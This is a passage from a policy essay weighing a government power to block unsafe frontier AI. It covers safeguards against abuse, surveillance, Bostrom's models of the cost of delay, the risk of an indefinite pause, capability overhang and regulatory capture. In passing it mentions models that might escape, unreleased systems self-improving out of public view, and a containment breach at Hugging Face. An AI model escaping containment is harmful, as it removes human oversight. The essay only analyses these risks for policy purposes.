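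One reply is that governments already have similar powers. If Congress rejected a law on blocking unsafe AI, officials would still have export controls and procurement rules. A dedicated law could make abuse less likely, but only if officials had to use it instead of those older powers. If it just added to them, it would make matters worse. Another reply is that an unrestrained race also concentrates power. Katzke and Futerman expect the winner to dominate its fellow citizens as well as its rivals.

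### What legal safeguards can do

Published standards let a developer compare its treatment with that of its rivals. If officials block one model and leave an equally dangerous one on sale, they have to explain the difference. Standards also give judges more to review than an official's fears, which matters because the appeals court in Washington was so reluctant to second-guess the military. Independent evaluators also help, because an official who wanted to punish a critic would need test results from people outside the dispute.

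A right of appeal helps much less if the courts are slow. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the law behind the surviving designation lets a company ask for judicial review within 60 days of being notified. Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March and got its answer 200 days later. In that time, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the time a developer won an appeal that took this long, the blocked model could be out of date.

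Time limits would put the burden of delay on the government. An order might, for instance, lapse after 14 days unless a court renewed it. But a dangerous model could then come back online if a judge needed three weeks to understand the evidence. A sensible rule would let a court extend the order briefly on modest evidence and require stronger evidence for each further extension.

These safeguards work best against careless decisions and petty favouritism, but they would do little against a government that chose the evaluators for their loyalty or ignored the courts.

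### How much surveillance full prevention would need

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes how far a government might have to go to prevent every disaster. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but the few people who did would be enough to cause a disaster.

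Bostrom argues that a world with such a technology would probably be devastated unless it left the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't watch people closely enough to stop every crime in advance, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He therefore sees extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance as the most general remedies. To illustrate the policing, he describes a tag that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones that constantly send recordings for computers to check. He leaves open whether the world is this vulnerable, and he warns that the same system could help a tyrant stay in power.

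Blocking frontier AI doesn't yet require anything like this, because only a few companies have enough chips to train the most capable models. But better methods would gradually change that. If they kept tripling each chip's effective output every year, a training run that needs 1 million chips today would need only eight in about 11 years, few enough to fit in one server. To prevent all such training, governments would have to monitor ordinary offices and eventually homes.

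How much liberty people would lose therefore depends heavily on how long the power has to work and how many failures they can tolerate. A government that wanted a decade to improve alignment and defences could rely mostly on inspecting large data centres, but preventing every dangerous model forever would require something much closer to Bostrom's tags.

Carlsmith worries most about international restraint that concentrates power and centralises AI development. A global authority that only blocked development could rely on counting chips. If it also had to decide when systems were safe enough to go ahead, he thinks that would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, unless countries shared their algorithms and other secrets. A more useful authority would also be more dangerous if one faction controlled it.

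### The cost of waiting

Bostrom, who did much to popularise the racing premise, argues against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If it kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years, compared with about 40 now.

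Launching immediately would give people a higher life expectancy than never launching as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years is more than 40 years, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The calculation doesn't include a delayed launch, so it isn't an argument against waiting a year.

#### A break-even calculation

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths at once, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A year's delay would then lose 62 million lives, or about 0.8 percent of the lives a catastrophe would take. The delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

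The table varies these assumptions. The last row is based on the assumption that, without a catastrophe, 100 million people would be born each year for the next 10,000 years, or 1 trillion in total.

| Who counts, and what the system would do | Lives lost to a year's delay | Lives lost in a catastrophe | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only; the system prevents every death | 62 million | 8 billion | 0.8 percentage points |
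| Living people only; the system prevents 5 percent of deaths | 3 million | 8 billion | 0.04 percentage points |
| Future generations too; the system prevents every death | 62 million | 1 trillion | 0.006 percentage points |

Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, but the fourth lowers it by only about 0.7. Someone who counts only living people should therefore wait about three years if the system would prevent every death. Someone who also counts future generations should wait about 49 years.

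Waiting also carries dangers. If each year without superintelligence had a 0.1 percent chance of ending in extinction from some other cause, such as an engineered pandemic, and superintelligence would remove that danger, the 49 years would fall to about 22. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two dangers. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

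Bostrom's basic model favours earlier launches than the first row of the table. If *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or no time at all if this comes out negative. With a 10 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives an immediate launch.

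Much of the difference comes from the death rate. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. But old people account for most deaths, and only about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies in a year. With that figure, his formula gives a wait of about four and a half years. This is longer than three years because the formula also includes the life people enjoy while they wait and the chance that an early launch would have failed. His model therefore overstates the harm from short delays, though less so for delays of several decades, because today's young people would grow old in that time.

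By this calculation, two people who agree on every risk could still differ by decades on the best timing if only one of them counts people who don't exist yet. That makes the dispute hard to settle with better evidence. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supports acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances (*Full speed ahead*). In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied to critics that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

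#### When a delay does the most good

Bostrom's more detailed models give some support to a power to block. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to matter, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A check between training and deployment fits this advice much better than an early ban on training, if the check also covers risky internal use.

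Most blocks would also do far less harm than a delay to superintelligence. If a regulator held back one model for six months, hospitals and researchers could keep using the previous one, so they would lose only the new model's improvements during that time. The losses would still add up if the regulator made many mistakes, and a regulator that relies on imperfect tests could easily block more safe models than unsafe ones.

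### Whether a temporary pause would end

People who agree to a short delay may get a very long one. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably mean an "AI winter", a period in which investors lose interest. In wolajacy's view, AI progress depends on huge investment and on the slower, long-run improvement of computer chips. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause could scare investors away, and restarting would be difficult. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

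On Bostrom's figures, a permanent ban would deprive living people of 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years of life each, which is almost as bad as a catastrophe. So a pause that lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point would not be worthwhile if it had much more than a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent. Someone who counts future generations could accept a much higher chance, because people would go on being born under a ban but not after extinction.

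Some past restrictions on research were temporary, and others have lasted. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, compares several in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Scientists soon ended their moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the US government lifted its pause in funding for some research on making viruses more dangerous. Bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit remain in place. AI seems closer to the research that resumed, since it already has many paying customers and its developers would be eager to start again.

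In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks AI development, once stopped, is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares this worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She also thinks the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little. That is hard to dispute if future generations count, but less obvious for an 80-year-old hoping for a cure.

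A power to block could be used to delay AI development indefinitely, and some people do want a pause without an end date. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes plans for a global pause that would last for decades, or that its supporters would "fortify" so that it could last indefinitely. Bostrom points out that the people in charge could always prefer to wait a little longer, however sincere they were at the start. Competition would probably prevent endless postponement, so he worries about it more where one international body controls the timing. A law could make that body's ban expire each year unless renewed, and require the body to state in advance what evidence would end it.

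### Ways a block could make AI more dangerous

#### Capability that builds up

A ban on large training runs would not stop engineers from making more chips or finding better methods. If effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as extra chips, kept growing sixfold a year, it would be 36 times higher after a two-year ban. The first developer to resume training could make that jump at once. Without the ban, a model trained with six times the computing power would have come first, and people would have had a year to find its flaws before the 36-fold model arrived.

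Karnofsky warns in *We're Not Ready* that lifting a ban on larger training runs could lead to extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race. A regulator could reduce this danger by allowing larger runs in steps. It could also limit the supply of chips during the ban, but it could not limit the invention of new methods.

The objection that capability would build up during a pause conflicts with the fear of an AI winter. If investors withdrew, companies would buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers, so less capability would build up. If companies kept buying chips because they expected a restart, the pause would be unlikely to become permanent. Either problem could occur, but both are unlikely to be severe at the same time.

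Blocking only public releases would let unreleased models build up, since developers could keep training better ones and using them for their own research. Outsiders would then have little experience with the systems that mattered most, and recursive self-improvement could continue out of public view.

#### Work that moves elsewhere

A strict rule may push AI development into secret projects or less careful countries. American politicians usually give the example of a Chinese developer. Bostrom mentions that if a ban exempted national security, developers might move their work from civilian companies to the military, with less openness and more emphasis on destructive uses. Karnofsky expects that under a poorly enforced scheme, cautious people would obey and drop out while less cautious people raced ahead.

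Blocking the leading companies could also waste their lead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford expensive precautions. He expects that if the leaders stopped now, those behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says this didn't affect his views.) Alexander makes a similar point about voluntary pauses. He argues that if no global agreement is possible, careful companies should save their lead for safety research on the most advanced systems.

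In reply, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop its frontier training, move the staff who worked on it to alignment and product work, and resume if its pause does not lead others to pause. A government could attach a similar condition to an order meant only to gain time for negotiations. The condition would make little sense in an order blocking a model that might escape, because a foreign rival's carelessness would not make that model safer.

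#### Protection for the biggest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The largest AI companies can afford to comply with rules that would cripple a newcomer. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend half.

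Karpf thinks some proposals favour Anthropic, including a requirement for every company to adopt tests that Anthropic already uses. He compares evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's fraudulent accounts. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. These criticisms apply most strongly to voluntary schemes. A public agency with its own testers could avoid some of the problem, though industry salaries would still tempt its testers.

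A law could spare small companies by covering only models above a certain level of computing power or capability. But it could not exempt a small company that had built a dangerous model, so the burden on newcomers near the frontier would remain.

Less competition might also make AI safer. In most cases in Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams makes disaster more likely, and Decker thinks companies need some market power to pay for precautions. Customers would pay higher prices and a few companies would gain more influence, but a race with three developers could be easier to slow than one with ten. People who worry mostly about concentrated power will not think this benefit justifies the companies' added influence.

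#### A later and larger first failure

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that preventing small failures can make the first serious one worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now than to help her climb to a height where the fall would kill her.

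Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

Suppose the damage from a failure doubles with each generation of AI. If blocking unsafe models postponed the first serious failure from the third generation to the sixth, that failure would do eight times as much damage. Counting only the first failure, blocking would be worthwhile only if it had more than a seven in eight chance of preventing serious failure altogether.

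Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures could be near-perfect. The measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and they require very precise control, whereas almost any careless use of power can do harm. Even if AI helped defenders and attackers equally, the balance between them would fluctuate, and a brief advantage for attackers could be enough to cause a disaster.

The third premise is the weakest part of the argument when people apply it to a power to block. Chalk helps the climber go higher, but a power that limited AI's capabilities would stop her from climbing. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument might support. Their objection is much stronger against a regulator that blocks one faulty model at a time while developers keep building more powerful ones.

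An early failure also helps only if people respond to it. If the climber breaks her ankle, recovers and starts up the same cliff, she may still fall from the top. The breach at Hugging Face led OpenAI to improve its containment, but it led to only a short pause in training. It was also far smaller than the failures Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, which kill at least 10,000 people. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make each later climb worse too. This doesn't follow if developers learn from the near misses that a good regulator would make them report.

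### Which costs depend on the design

Governments could avoid some of these costs by designing the power well, but every version would have others.

| Cost | What would reduce it | What would remain in any version |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation and favouritism | Published standards, independent tests, fast appeals and orders that expire | Somebody must decide ambiguous cases and could decide them unfairly |
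| Surveillance | Limiting inspections to large data centres | Officials need access to private companies' secrets |
| Lost benefits | Blocking particular uses while research continues | Some safe systems have to wait |
| A pause that never ends | Regular votes on renewal and clear conditions for lifting it | Later governments can change the conditions |
| Sudden progress afterwards | Lifting limits in steps and checking internal use | Researchers keep finding better methods |
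| Work moving elsewhere | International agreement, with no military exemption | Some developers will look for weaker rules or work in secret |
| Protection for large companies | Exemptions for less capable models and publicly funded testing | Rules weigh more heavily on smaller companies near the frontier |
| A worse first failure | Limiting capabilities and sharing reports of near misses | A failure that gets past the regulator may involve a more powerful system |

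The least harmful versions of a power to block would require governments to give up a good deal of freedom. Officials would have to publish standards that critics could use against them in court, let their own orders expire, and accept limits on military AI. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 fighting one company's attempt to restrict the Pentagon's use of a model.
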